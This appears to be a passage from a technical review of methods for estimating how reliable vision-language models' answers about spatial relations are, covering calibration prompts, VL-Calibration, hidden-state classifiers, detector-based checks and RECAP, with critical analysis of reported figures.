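IsoBench presents the same problem either as a picture or as text, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as a formula. On the mathematics problems, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. The model did worse with pictures, and its stated confidence didn't fall to match. Someone asking where the cat is has only the picture to give the model, so the larger error is more relevant to spatial questions.

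Xuan and colleagues also tried to lower the calibration error with a two-stage prompt. They first told the model only to describe the image in detail and give its confidence in the description, then to solve the problem and give a confidence that takes the first into account. On IsoBench pictures, this reduced the error from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B model. Asking for an answer first and a confidence afterwards did nearly as well, with errors of 0.436 and 0.402.

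Part of the improvement in calibration comes from better answers. The 72B model's accuracy rose from 53.7 to 57.0%, and if the model is overconfident throughout, that alone would cut its calibration error by 0.033, half of the total reduction. The prompt takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but a calibration error of 0.365 is still far too high to trust the stated percentage.

The method also has the same weakness as agreement. If the model misreads the picture and describes the cup as on the wrong side, it can be as confident in that description as in its answer.

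### Training separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration, the method of Xiao and colleagues, makes a similar division but trains the model to use it. The model first writes what it sees and then reasons from that description. It gives each part a confidence from 0 to 10, which the method rescales to a number between 0 and 1. Let v be the confidence in seeing and s the confidence in reasoning. The confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

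c = 2vs / (v + s)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. If the model has a confidence of 0.2 in what it saw and 1 in its reasoning, c is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Training uses reinforcement learning: the model writes eight responses to each question, and the training makes responses with a higher reward more likely. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

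R = y − 2(c − y)² − 0.4(v − q)²

The first term rewards a right answer. The second penalises a confidence far from 1 when the answer is right or far from 0 when it is wrong. The third does the same for seeing, but there are no labels for whether the model saw correctly, so Xiao and colleagues use an estimate q in their place. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change (D). They also measure how spread out those probabilities are with the full image (H, the entropy). The estimate rises with

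log D − log H

so a description gets a high q if it depends on the image and the model had few alternatives in mind for each word. A further adjustment increases the penalty on uncertain words in the description when the final answer is wrong.

On 13 benchmarks, the average calibration error of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. For the 8B model, the calibration error fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and the AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.764. The rise in AUROC matters most for filtering, because rescaling the confidence scores could not have produced it.

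Most of the gain, however, can be achieved without separating the two confidences. RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence with the same kind of penalty, brings the 4B model to a calibration error of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694, which is about four fifths of the improvement in calibration error and 70% of the improvement in AUROC. Splitting the confidence in two without the estimate q gives almost the same results as RLCR (0.164 and 0.682). Adding q gives 0.121 and 0.751, and the adjustment for uncertain words accounts for the rest of the gain.

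None of the 13 benchmarks has separate results for spatial relations. On the SuperCLEVR counting questions, the 4B model's AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.797 while its calibration error stayed very low. On LogicVista, which is partly spatial, the model's calibration error fell only from 0.315 to 0.203.

The method is worth testing on left and right before relying on it, because it could make a model confident in a consistent misreading. If a model consistently reads the woman's left as her right, its description still depends on the image, since hiding most of the image would change it, and the model assigns little probability to alternatives. Both give it a high q, so the third term of the reward would teach it to be confident in the misreading. The second term would discourage that confidence, but only if the training questions include enough cases where the misreading leads to a wrong answer.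 When Xiao and colleagues reviewed the trained model's confident errors, they found that the most common cause was seeing something that wasn't in the image or misreading something that was.

### A classifier on hidden states

The last method, from *HALP* (Kogilathota, G and colleagues, 2026), predicts whether a VLM will answer wrongly before it writes any tokens. The VLM processes the image and question once, as it must do anyway, and a small neural network turns one of the resulting vectors into a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of an error. The network runs in 10 to 15 milliseconds.

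To train the classifiers, the researchers put 10,000 questions from six existing benchmarks to eight open models and had GPT-4 mark each answer by comparing it with the correct one. GPT-4's marks matched those of human annotators in 97% of a sample of 200. Each model had its own classifier, trained on four fifths of the questions and evaluated on the rest.

The best vector was usually the hidden state at the last token of the question, where the model has combined the image with the text. When taken from the final layer, this vector gave an average AUROC of 0.873 over the eight models. The AUROC was between 0.896 and 0.935 for seven of them and 0.614 for FastVLM-7B. The image vector alone, before the model has processed the question, gave an average of 0.694.

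That second figure calls for caution because the image vector can't show whether a particular question about the picture is easy or hard, so the classifier must be using the kind of picture. The six benchmarks differ in their pictures and their difficulty, and a classifier can score well on the mixture by learning which kinds of input cause trouble. If a spatial test includes "The cat is left of the laptop" and "The cat is right of the laptop" for the same photograph, a classifier that uses only the image vector must give both statements the same score.

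Kogilathota and colleagues did test spatial questions, which make up 1,774 of the 10,000. They also report results for 1,720 questions about relationships between objects, some of them spatial. Errors on these were the hardest of the four types to predict, with an AUROC of 0.708 compared with 0.804 to 0.878 for the others. That figure is uncertain because errors were rare. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 15 of the relationship questions wrong (0.87%), and the fifth of the data held out for evaluation would contain only about three of those errors.

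The paper lists spatial reasoning among the low-risk areas that could support more automated use. A low error rate on these benchmarks gives some support for that, but the same VLM may do much worse on a harder set like What'sUp. Someone with harder spatial questions needs the classifier to find the errors, and it does worst on relationship errors.

Rejecting answers by this score would also discard many correct ones. At the threshold that best balanced catching errors against keeping correct answers, the classifiers for the seven better models caught 57 to 80% of the errors, but about half of the answers they rejected were correct. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to measure the results.

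A classifier can in principle catch a mistake that the model makes every time, which agreement cannot do, provided the training labels mark it as an error and the model's hidden states differ from those behind right answers. It cannot catch a kind of mistake that is missing from its training questions. Each new model also needs its own classifier, trained on a new set of marked answers.

### What to use with the access available

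When only the model's text output is available, agreement among repeated answers is the better measure of confidence if the model reasons before it answers and the budget allows about ten calls. With only one or two calls, the fallback is to ask the model how confident it is, preferably with a separate question about what the image shows. The percentages it gives need correcting against labelled examples before anyone uses them as probabilities.

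When token probabilities are available, the first thing to try on a simple spatial question is a yes/no answer without reasoning, scored by its margin. This takes one call, and the margin is the signal with the most direct evidence on spatial relations, though that evidence is mixed. Treating "yes" and "no" answers separately made LLaVA's margin much more informative on What'sUp, so it is worth doing. If reasoning makes the answers much more accurate, letting the model reason and measuring agreement across sampled answers is better than continuing to use the token probability.

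A classifier on hidden states takes little compute to train and run if the model's weights are open and there is a good supply of labelled spatial questions. Kogilathota and colleagues needed about 10 hours on a single consumer graphics card for all eight models. Retraining the VLM itself, as in VL-Calibration, took about 240 hours on H200 data-centre processors for the 4B model and 450 for the 8B. That much compute is hard to justify for the confidence score alone, but the retraining also improved accuracy.

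For any of these signals, the labelled questions should include some on which the model consistently makes the same mistake, such as confusing the viewer's left with the object's own left. Without them, every signal will look more reliable than it is.

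## Checking the answer against detected object positions

Asking a VLM the same question again won't expose a mistake it makes every time. An object detector provides an external check because it locates the objects in the image without using the VLM's answer. If the VLM puts the dog on the left of the person and the detector finds it on the right, at least one of them is wrong. In January 2026, Imran and Lee turned this idea into a confidence score that estimates the probability that the VLM's answer is right, without changing the answer.

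The VLM first gives the relation between two objects. GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for objects the user names, then returns a box and a score between 0 and 1 for each object. A fixed rule turns the two boxes into a relation and compares it with the VLM's answer. A small classifier then combines this comparison with three other signals.

### From two boxes to a geometric score

Each box has a left, top, right and bottom edge in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the image. The centre of box i is

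pᵢ = ((left + right) / 2, (top + bottom) / 2)

Let Δx be the horizontal distance from the centre of o₁ to the centre of o₂, positive if o₂ is further right, and Δy the vertical distance, positive if o₂ is lower. The rule uses whichever distance is longer:

| Longer distance | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | o₁ is left of o₂ | o₁ is right of o₂ |
| Δy | o₁ is above o₂ | o₁ is below o₂ |

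With d for the size of the longer distance, the geometric confidence is

α = 0.5 + 0.5 · min(1, d / 100) if the VLM's answer matches the boxes

α = 0.2 if it contradicts them

The score also depends on how sure the detector was. With c̄ for the mean of the two detection scores, the adjusted confidence is

α · (0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(c̄ − 0.3))))

If either object has a detection score below 0.3, the system treats it as missing and sets the confidence to zero.

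Suppose the detector puts a cat in the box (100, 200, 220, 320) and a laptop in the box (300, 100, 400, 340). The centres are (160, 260) and (350, 220), so Δx is 190 and Δy is −40. Δx is positive and larger in magnitude than Δy, so the cat is left of the laptop. If the VLM said "left", α is 1, because 190 pixels is more than 100. With a mean detection score of 0.55, the adjustment multiplies α by 0.96. The geometric confidence is about 0.96 if the VLM said "left" and 0.19 if it said "right".

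The rule discards the shorter distance, even when it is large. If the laptop were 150 pixels lower than the cat, the cat would be clearly above it as well as left of it, but the rule would still return only "left". A VLM that answered "above" would be right but wouldn't match. It is unclear from the formula whether such an answer counts as a contradiction. The formula also doesn't cover "near", one of the five relations in the study, because no arrangement of boxes produces it.

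### Four features and a classifier

The classifier receives four numbers for each answer:

- the geometric confidence;
- the separation of the boxes, which is 1 minus the area they share divided by the area they cover together;
- the mean detection score c̄;
- the VLM's token confidence (for CLIP, its similarity score).

The cat's and laptop's boxes don't overlap, so their separation is 1. It would still be 1 if the boxes touched at the edges. Separation can also be high when one object lies entirely within the other's box. If a cup's box is 50 by 50 pixels and lies inside a table's box of 500 by 300, their separation is 0.98, because the shared area is a small part of the total area.

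Imran and Lee combine the four numbers with XGBoost, using 100 small decision trees built one after another. Each tree checks at most three conditions in a row, such as whether the separation is below 0.9, and adds a correction to the sum of the earlier trees' outputs. Checking several conditions lets one tree treat a contradiction differently depending on whether the boxes overlap. XGBoost converts the final sum into a probability that the VLM is right.

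The researchers fitted the trees to 70% of a set of 705 VSR samples (about 494) and used the rest to choose settings. They tested the classifier on 312 others. They kept only four features because an earlier version with ten had a larger gap between its AUROC on the fitting data and on the validation data (0.12, compared with 0.10 for four features).

### Results on BLIP-2 and CLIP

The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the system accepts. Both depend on a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.502 for BLIP-2 and 0.380 for CLIP using the validation data.

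| Confidence score | VLM | AUROC | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Coverage at 60% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric confidence only | BLIP-2 | 0.493 | 48.4 | 90.8 | 27.6 |
| Text-based baseline | BLIP-2 | 0.503 | 51.6 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Four features, XGBoost | BLIP-2 | 0.674 | 76.9 | 26.1 | 61.9 |
| Geometric confidence only | CLIP | 0.509 | 50.9 | 55.6 | 4.2 |
| Text-based baseline | CLIP | 0.502 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
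| Four features, XGBoost | CLIP | 0.583 | 60.7 | 70.4 | 54.5 |

The paper gives no error margins. With 312 cases, about half of them correct answers, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.03. The score for BLIP-2 is well above chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.73. For CLIP the interval is about 0.52 to 0.65, so the classifier may be barely better than guessing. VSR would have allowed a larger test. Its test split alone has 245 statements about left and right, 543 about above, below and on, and 225 about proximity, according to the RECAP study by Liu and colleagues.

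An AUROC of 0.674 is useful but modest. At the threshold for BLIP-2, the precision and recall imply that the system accepts 52 answers, 40 of them right, and rejects the other 260, including 113 right ones. A user who can refer five out of six questions to a person might accept this, but 12 wrong answers in 52 is a lot for a robot to act on.

The ratios between coverages are less informative than they look. At 60% accuracy, the four features keep 19 times as many of BLIP-2's answers as the text-based baseline does, but the baseline's 3.2% coverage is only ten answers. When a model is right about half the time, a random ranking can easily have six right answers in its top ten.

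The check adds 87 milliseconds per image, nearly all of it for the detector, to the 190 milliseconds BLIP-2 takes on an RTX A6000 graphics card. The text-based baseline takes 950 milliseconds for five queries. Imran and Lee describe their method as 11 times faster, but that figure compares only the added 87 milliseconds with all five queries. Counting the VLM's own answer, the whole system takes 277 milliseconds, which is 3.4 times faster than the five queries.

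### The text-based baseline

The comparison is weak evidence about text-based methods in general, partly because it is unclear which method the baseline represents. Imran and Lee attribute it to "Khan et al." and describe it as agreement across five prompts combined with a stated confidence. But their bibliography lists a different paper under that name, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, which is by Press and colleagues. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), that paper tested GPT-3 models on text-only questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

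The intended source may be Khan and Fu's *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), but its method is different too. Khan and Fu train a second, smaller model that takes the image and the VLM's answer and writes new questions that should have the same answer. They measure confidence by the VLM's agreement across these questions and don't use its stated confidence. On three sets of general visual questions, answers with higher agreement were more often right, though the link was weakest on questions written to make models fail.

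On BLIP-2, the baseline in the table accepts every right answer, but only 51.6% of the answers it accepts are right, so it evidently gave almost everything a passing score. This shows that this version of the method failed on this model, but it doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that textual self-assessment "fundamentally fails for spatial reasoning".

### Where the improvement comes from

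The most surprising number in the table is 0.493. Agreement with the boxes is supposed to be the objective check, yet on its own it ranks BLIP-2's answers no better than chance. The researchers also removed each feature in turn and tested the classifier again:

| Features used for BLIP-2 | AUROC | Coverage at 60% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.674 | 61.9 |
| Without token confidence | 0.668 | 60.1 |
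| Without detection score | 0.641 | 54.3 |
| Without separation | 0.612 | 48.7 |
| Without geometric confidence | 0.503 | 27.6 |
| Geometric confidence only, no classifier | 0.493 | 27.6 |

The classifier needs the geometric confidence, because the other three features rank answers no better than chance without it. The geometric confidence by itself also ranks them at chance, so all of the improvement comes from combining it with the other features, which could happen in at least two ways.

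The raw geometric score may rank the cases badly. It gives zero to an answer about a missing object, 0.2 to an answer that contradicts the detected positions, and more to one that matches them. If answers about missing objects are often right, the raw score ranks them too low, but decision trees can learn to rank them above the contradictions. A classifier trained on geometric confidence alone would show how much this matters. The paper doesn't test one, and its "geometric only" row uses the raw score.

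The other possibility is that agreement with the boxes makes an answer more likely to be right for some kinds of picture and less likely for others. Take 200 answers, half about separate objects and half about overlapping ones. In each half, 50 answers match the boxes and 50 don't. Suppose that among separate objects, 35 of the matching answers and 15 of the non-matching ones are right, while among overlapping objects, 15 of the matching answers and 35 of the non-matching ones are right. Overall, half of the matching answers are right and so are half of the non-matching ones, which gives agreement an AUROC of 0.5. A classifier that also uses overlap can separate the two groups with 70% right answers from the two with 30%, for an AUROC of 0.70. Such a classifier would be useful, but it would hardly be verifying the geometry, because it would rate answers about overlapping objects as more reliable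 when they contradict the boxes.

Imran and Lee base their case for outside checks mainly on feature importance, which measures how much each feature contributed to the trees' decisions. For BLIP-2, the three features from the detector account for 87.4% of the total importance and token confidence for 12.7%. These shares add up to about 100% regardless of how well the classifier predicts. If all four features were equally important, the three from the detector would have 75% of the total, and for CLIP they have 80.1%. Geometric confidence has the largest share for both models but by itself ranks answers no better than chance, so high importance doesn't mean that a feature is sufficient on its own.

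Removing features provides better evidence. It suggests that token confidence adds almost nothing here, although with 312 cases, differences of 0.006 or even 0.033 could be due to chance.

### What the study counts as a right answer

VSR labels statements as true or false, but the VLM in this study answers an open question, so Imran and Lee need a rule for when its answer is right. They count the answer as right if it names the relation in a true statement or, when the statement is false, a relation incompatible with the stated one.

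In practice, an answer seems to count as correct if it names a different relation from the one in the false statement. Three of the paper's four published examples have false statements with "below", such as "The bed is below the suitcase". BLIP-2 answered "left" each time, and the study counts all three answers as correct. But a bed can be both left of a suitcase and below it, so "left" doesn't contradict the statement. The rule also doesn't check whether the bed is on the left, so if differing from "below" is enough, the answer "right" would have counted as correct too.

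A model can therefore score about 50% without looking at the picture. If it never named the relation in the statement, it would be wrong on every true statement and right on every false one. By the count in *CREG*, 51% of VSR's statements are true, so such a model would score 49% on the full dataset. The abstract's accuracies of 49% for CLIP and 54% for BLIP-2 are close to that score, though the share of true statements among the 312 test samples may differ.

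The rule also makes the classifier's task partly impossible. Suppose the bed in a photograph is above and to the left of the suitcase, and the VLM answers "left". That answer counts as wrong if the VSR statement is "The bed is above the suitcase", which is true, but as right if the statement is "The bed is below the suitcase", which is false. None of the four features depends on the statement, so they are identical in both cases and no classifier could tell the cases apart.

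One example that the paper presents as a success has a related problem. The true statement is that a cat is above a toilet, but BLIP-2 answers "left" and the boxes give "right". The classifier's confidence is only 0.08, so it rejects BLIP-2's answer. But "above", the answer counted as correct, wouldn't have matched the boxes either.

VSR's labels for left and right cause further disagreements. In the VSR paper, Liu and colleagues told annotators to mark a left or right statement as true if it holds from either the viewer's position or the object's own. In one of their pictures, a potted plant is left of a bench from the viewer's position but on the bench's own right. The statement that the plant is at the right side of the bench is labelled true, but box centres would contradict it.

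These problems may partly explain why geometric confidence ranks answers no better than chance, so the low score is weak evidence against checking positions. They also make the 0.674 hard to interpret, because it measures how well the classifier predicts this rule's output. A user who wants to know whether the bed is on the left needs labels for that question.

### Scene graphs, and figures that do not fit together

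Imran and Lee propose scene graphs as an application. A scene graph describes an image as a network of objects connected by edges labelled with their relations. Their system queries the VLM about each pair of objects and keeps an edge only if the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold. An image with ten objects has 45 pairs, and the same detector boxes can be used to check all of them, so the average computation per edge falls as the graph grows.

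The main result for this application can't be right as stated. According to the abstract, filtering raises the precision of the edges from 52.1% to 78.3% and retains 68.2% of them. Of every 100 edges, that would leave about 53 correct ones after filtering, when only about 52 were correct before.

The paper also gives an F1 score of 72.8% for this setting. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it has almost exactly that value if 68.2% is the recall. The filter would then keep about 45% of all edges. But a recall of 68.2% doesn't fit the rest of the paper either. BLIP-2's recall on the test set is only 26.1% at a threshold of 0.502, and the scene-graph result uses a threshold of 0.6, which can't keep more answers. The 68.2% could be right only if it came from other data, and the paper doesn't mention any.

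BLIP-2's overall accuracy is also uncertain. The abstract gives 54%, the scene-graph result starts from 52.1%, and the text-based baseline implies 51.6%. The main result implies a fourth figure. For any accuracy near 50%, its precision of 76.9% and recall of 26.1% require 40 right answers among 52 accepted and 153 right answers in all, which is an accuracy of 49.0%. The same calculation for CLIP gives 169 right answers, or 54.2%. The abstract may have swapped the two models' accuracies, although not every row of the results table fits these counts.

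A swap would also explain why the paper reports 91.7% coverage for BLIP-2, rather than 100%, at a target accuracy of 50%. If BLIP-2 were right 54% of the time, a user could accept every answer and still meet the target, but at 49.0% the user would have to reject a few.

The precision in the scene-graph table also looks too high. For BLIP-2 at the 60% precision target, the table gives a precision of 69.5% with 61.9% coverage, which is 193 edges with about 134 correct. The user could then accept another 30 edges, all of them wrong, and still have 60% precision, so coverage at that target should be at least 71%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with an AUROC of 0.674, precision at 61.9% coverage would be about 59%. The coverage figure is therefore plausible for a 60% target, and the 69.5% precision is probably a mistake.

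The published examples don't match the method's formulas. The geometric baseline gives a confidence of 0.59 for the cat and the toilet, but the score can't exceed 0.2 when the detected positions contradict the answer. It also gives 0.26 and 0.33 for two pictures that should score zero because the detector found no usable pair of objects. BLIP-2's answers for those two pictures count as right, but the classifier's confidence is 0.46 and 0.40, below BLIP-2's threshold. The system would therefore reject two right answers, yet the paper marks both decisions as correct.

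The AUROC of 0.674 may still be correct, but someone should reproduce it before anyone relies on it. No replication or corrected version appears to have been published.

### When the boxes mislead

The check depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector misses an object, the VLM's answer can't be checked. If the picture shows two cups and the question is about one of them, the detector may return the wrong cup with a high score. Imran and Lee list crowded scenes, small objects and hidden objects among the limitations of their method.

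Their test set contains few such cases because Liu and colleagues had already removed them when they built VSR. They dropped every image with more than one object of either named kind, and every image in which either object covered fewer than 30,000 pixels, about a tenth of a 640 by 480 photograph. The detector would probably fail more often for a robot looking for a mug across a kitchen than it did in the study.

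The fixed scale of 100 pixels is another weakness. Shrinking the photograph of the cat and the laptop to a quarter of its width and height reduces the distance between the centres from 190 pixels to 47.5. With the same detection scores, the confidence in "left" drops from 0.96 to 0.71, though nothing in the scene has changed. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, 100 pixels is only 2.5% of the width, yet two objects with centres that close horizontally could get the full score for "left" if their centres were even closer vertically.

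A detector doesn't help catch mistakes about whose left is meant. In the example of the woman facing the camera with a cup in her left hand, the model's wrong answer, "right", matches the boxes. Box centres don't measure depth, so the check doesn't cover "in front of" or "behind".

The study tests only BLIP-2 and CLIP, which date from 2023 and 2021. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a disagreement with the detector is less likely to be the VLM's error. Suppose the only options are left and right, the boxes give the right answer 90% of the time, and the VLM's errors are unrelated to the detector's. If the VLM is right half the time, it is wrong in 90% of disagreements. If it is right 95% of the time, it is wrong in only 32% of them, and rejecting every disagreement would discard about two right answers for each wrong one. The remaining answers would still be more than 99% right, so the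 check could be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. But the calculation assumes unrelated errors, and an object that is dark or half hidden may cause both systems to make mistakes.

RECAP (Liu and colleagues) could have provided a comparison on newer models, but it excluded detector features because its own method works without bounding boxes.

### Other ways to use detected positions

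Object boxes that are good enough to check an answer may also be good enough to produce one. *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models* (Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre, 2024) tested this on VSR with language models that never see the image. A detector lists the objects, with four numbers after each name giving the position of its box on a grid. The language model reads this list with the VSR statement and judges whether the statement is true.

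Training on VSR's own examples wasn't enough for the language models to benefit from the positions. Azkune and colleagues therefore generated a much larger set of training questions by applying simple rules to boxes in other images. After this training, the models did better on VSR than both the VLMs in the comparison and the rules. They also improved on relations that involve depth, which none of the rules covered.

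Imran and Lee don't report how often the relation derived from the boxes is right. If it were right more often than the VLM's answer, a user with simple left/right questions would do better to rely on the boxes and not ask the VLM.

The grid also avoids the pixel-scale problem, because Azkune and colleagues first divide all positions by the width and height of the image. In their view, two boxes are enough to determine whether one object is "left of" another, but not whether it is "close to" it, since one object may be much further from the camera. The boxes can determine "left of" only if the question specifies the viewer's left.

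Detectors can also help during training. *SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-VL models to write boxes for the relevant objects as they reason. The training rewards boxes that overlap those from a detector such as Grounding DINO, and gives more credit when the model was confident in the coordinates. It weights each reference box by the detector's own score, so doubtful detections count for less rather than being accepted or rejected at a fixed cutoff.

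A user could compare such a model's answer with the boxes it wrote, without running a detector. That check would be less independent, since the same model produces the answer and the boxes and may misplace an object the same way in both. It could also reject correct answers. In an example from Sultan and colleagues, a model without this training correctly places a lamp behind and to the right of a girl, but its boxes locate both the lamp and the girl poorly.

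A detector check on yes/no questions could start from a simpler score than the study's. For a statement that o₁ is left of o₂, the score is Δx divided by the image width, and for "above" it is Δy divided by the image height. In a 640 by 480 image, the cat and the laptop score 0.30 for "left" and −0.08 for "above", so the boxes support the first statement and are weak evidence against the second. Each relation is scored separately, so an object can count as both left of another and above it.

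Cases where the detector finds no match for an object, or more than one, need separate treatment, because neither is evidence that the VLM is wrong. The classifier can take each as a separate feature, or the system can refer those questions to a person. The labelled examples should record whether the statement is true of the picture from the point of view that the question specifies. These labels make it easy to test the VLM alone, the boxes alone and the combination on the same questions, and see whether the combination is worth the extra step.

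## Testing the opposite relation and the mirrored image

A VLM's answer to a follow-up question can be evidence against its original answer if the two questions have different correct answers. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether the cat is left of the laptop, one can ask whether the cat is right of the laptop, or mirror the photograph and repeat the original question. A model that uses the picture should now answer "no". If it is about as confident in "yes" as it was before, its original answer is weak evidence of where the cat is.

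Two 2026 methods turn this idea into a score without changing the VLM's original answer. In RECAP, Liu and colleagues ask the VLM about the opposite relation. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues mirror the image as part of a method called BCEA. Neither method retrains the VLM or uses a detector.

### How RECAP scores an answer

RECAP uses the yes/no margin, m, for questions of the form "Is [subject] [relation] [object]?" It computes the margin for the relation in the statement, for an incompatible relation and, in one case, for a relation that should also hold. A fixed table pairs them:

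| Relation in the statement | Incompatible relation | Should also hold |
|---|---|---|
| left of | right of | |
| above | below | |
| in front of | behind | |
| inside | contains | |
| on | below | above |

The first four pairs work in both directions. The table leaves out "near" and "far" because what counts as near depends on the scene.

If the model answered "yes" to a statement with relation r, and r′ is the incompatible relation, then

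score = m(r) − m(r′) − P

P applies only to the relation "on". It is half the absolute value of the margin for "above" when that margin is negative, and zero otherwise. A higher score means a more reliable answer.

Suppose the model says "yes" to a statement about a cat and to another about a lamp:

| Statement | Margin | Margin of the opposite | Plain confidence | RECAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
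| The cat is left of the laptop | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| The lamp is left of the sofa | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The answer about the cat ranks higher by plain confidence, but the model is almost as confident that the cat is right of the laptop. The model is less confident in its answer about the lamp, but it rejects the opposite relation, so RECAP ranks that answer higher.

A "no" needs a different rule, because a statement can be false without its opposite being true. A mug beside a table is neither on it nor below it. For a "no", RECAP therefore takes the strongest single piece of evidence against the statement:

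score = max(−m(r), m(r′), P)

Suppose the model correctly answers "no" when asked whether the mug is on the table, with margins of −2 for "on", −3 for "below" and −1 for "above". The score is the largest of 2, −3 and 0.5, which is 2. Reversing the sign of the "yes" formula without P would give −1, so the system would treat a correct answer as unreliable because the model had also rejected "below".

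The subtraction also removes a constant bias towards "yes". In the earlier example of a model that adds 2 to every margin, plain confidence was 1 for a correct "no" and 1.5 for a wrong "yes". If the picture supports each opposite as strongly as it counts against the statement, the opposites have margins of 5 and 2.5. RECAP then gives the correct "no" a score of 5 and the wrong "yes" a score of 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, so the correct answer ranks higher.

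### When plain confidence keeps a veto

RECAP can use this evidence alone or add a veto based on plain confidence. With the veto, it converts both scores into risk percentiles among a set of labelled examples and uses the higher one. For example, if an answer is riskier than 30% of the examples by the evidence and 90% by confidence, RECAP treats it as riskier than 90%.

Liu and colleagues also use the labelled examples to decide whether to use confidence as a veto. They do so only if the model affirms fewer than half of the false statements and its confidence ranks false affirmations better than chance. Both conditions must hold after allowing for sampling error, which they estimate from 1,000 resamples.

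They repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of each test set, each time using about a fifth of the images or groups as labelled examples. The procedure kept Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence as a veto in 19 splits on VSR and all 20 on What'sUp, but never kept InternVL's or LLaVA's. Their confidence may still be informative. InternVL's hallucination AUROC on What'sUp is 66.8, close to Qwen's 68.8, but InternVL fails the other condition because it affirms far more than half of the false statements.

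Excluding InternVL's confidence still seems to have been the right choice, since including it would have lowered the hallucination AUROC on GSR-Bench from 91.8 to 81.7. The exact rule for choosing a mode matters little for Qwen. Choosing instead whichever mode affirmed fewer false statements on the labelled examples changed accuracy and the false-assertion rate by less than 0.2 points.

### Gains over plain confidence

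The table gives RECAP's results at 80% coverage, with the change from plain confidence in brackets. The highest possible accuracy is what a perfect ranking of the same answers would achieve by rejecting only errors.

| Model and test set | Accuracy (%) | Highest possible accuracy (%) | False statements affirmed (%) | Hallucination AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSR | 85.3 (−0.3) | 99.5 | 14.8 (−2.0) | 72.9 (+3.3) |
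| Qwen3-VL-8B, What'sUp | 85.7 (+3.0) | 97.9 | 19.3 (−4.3) | 79.6 (+10.8) |
| InternVL3.5-8B, VSR | 66.8 (+4.7) | 73.4 | 80.2 (−14.4) | 74.7 (+14.4) |
| InternVL3.5-8B, What'sUp | 51.4 (+8.6) | 51.3 | 70.4 (−12.4) | 94.2 (+27.4) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VSR | 70.2 (+5.8) | 79.1 | 54.6 (−17.9) | 77.1 (+24.8) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, What'sUp | 58.6 (+12.6) | 59.4 | 58.0 (−17.8) | 90.9 (+39.8) |

Filtering by plain confidence raised the share of false statements that InternVL and LLaVA affirmed. RECAP lowers that share in all six rows. The gains in the last two columns are larger than sampling error would explain, though Qwen's gains on VSR are small and its accuracy there doesn't improve.

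On What'sUp, RECAP comes within a point of the highest possible accuracy for InternVL and LLaVA. InternVL's figure can slightly exceed this limit because coverage on new data is only about 80%. About half of InternVL's accepted answers are still wrong, because the model makes so many errors that a user would have to reject far more than a fifth of its answers to remove most of them. Averaged over all levels of coverage, RECAP reduces InternVL's selective risk on What'sUp from 43.0% to 25.8%.

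### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the improvement comes from asking about the opposite relation. Liu and colleagues first scored answers by the margin for the statement alone. Adding the opposite relation raised the hallucination AUROC by 10 to 29 points in five of the six settings, including from 61.2 to 90.6 for LLaVA on What'sUp. In those five settings, the separate rule for "no" changed the AUROC by at most 2.4 points, and the extra check for "on" made little difference.

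Qwen on VSR is the exception. Adding the opposite relation lowered its AUROC from 72.3 to 61.1, and the other two parts raised it only to 68.7. RECAP's small advantage over confidence in that setting depends on the veto.

RECAP's evidence score improves error ranking within both "yes" and "no" answers, so the gain doesn't come only from penalizing "yes" answers. For LLaVA on What'sUp, the score raises the error AUROC from 73.4 to 85.2 within "yes" answers and from 65.2 to 85.4 within "no" answers. It ranks errors better than confidence does in ten of the twelve combinations of model, test set and answer.

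But a much simpler method can achieve most of the same reduction in false affirmations if the user has labelled examples to train on. The researchers fitted one logistic regression that predicts errors from only the model's confidence and whether it said "yes" or "no", and another that uses all of RECAP's margins. Each cell gives accuracy and then the share of false statements affirmed, both in per cent at 80% coverage. The RECAP column uses the evidence score without the veto.

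| Model and test set | Confidence and answer, fitted | All margins, fitted | RECAP evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSR | 85.1 / 12.5 | 81.1 / 18.4 | 85.0 / 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, What'sUp | 94.0 / 6.3 | 95.0 / 5.0 | 85.1 / 20.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, VSR | 64.8 / 81.2 | 65.3 / 80.9 | 66.7 / 80.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, What'sUp | 50.5 / 70.9 | 51.1 / 70.7 | 51.2 / 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VSR | 66.3 / 58.8 | 68.7 / 58.8 | 69.9 / 55.2 |
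| LLaVA-1.5-7B, What'sUp | 55.6 / 59.6 | 56.9 / 58.9 | 58.6 / 58.0 |

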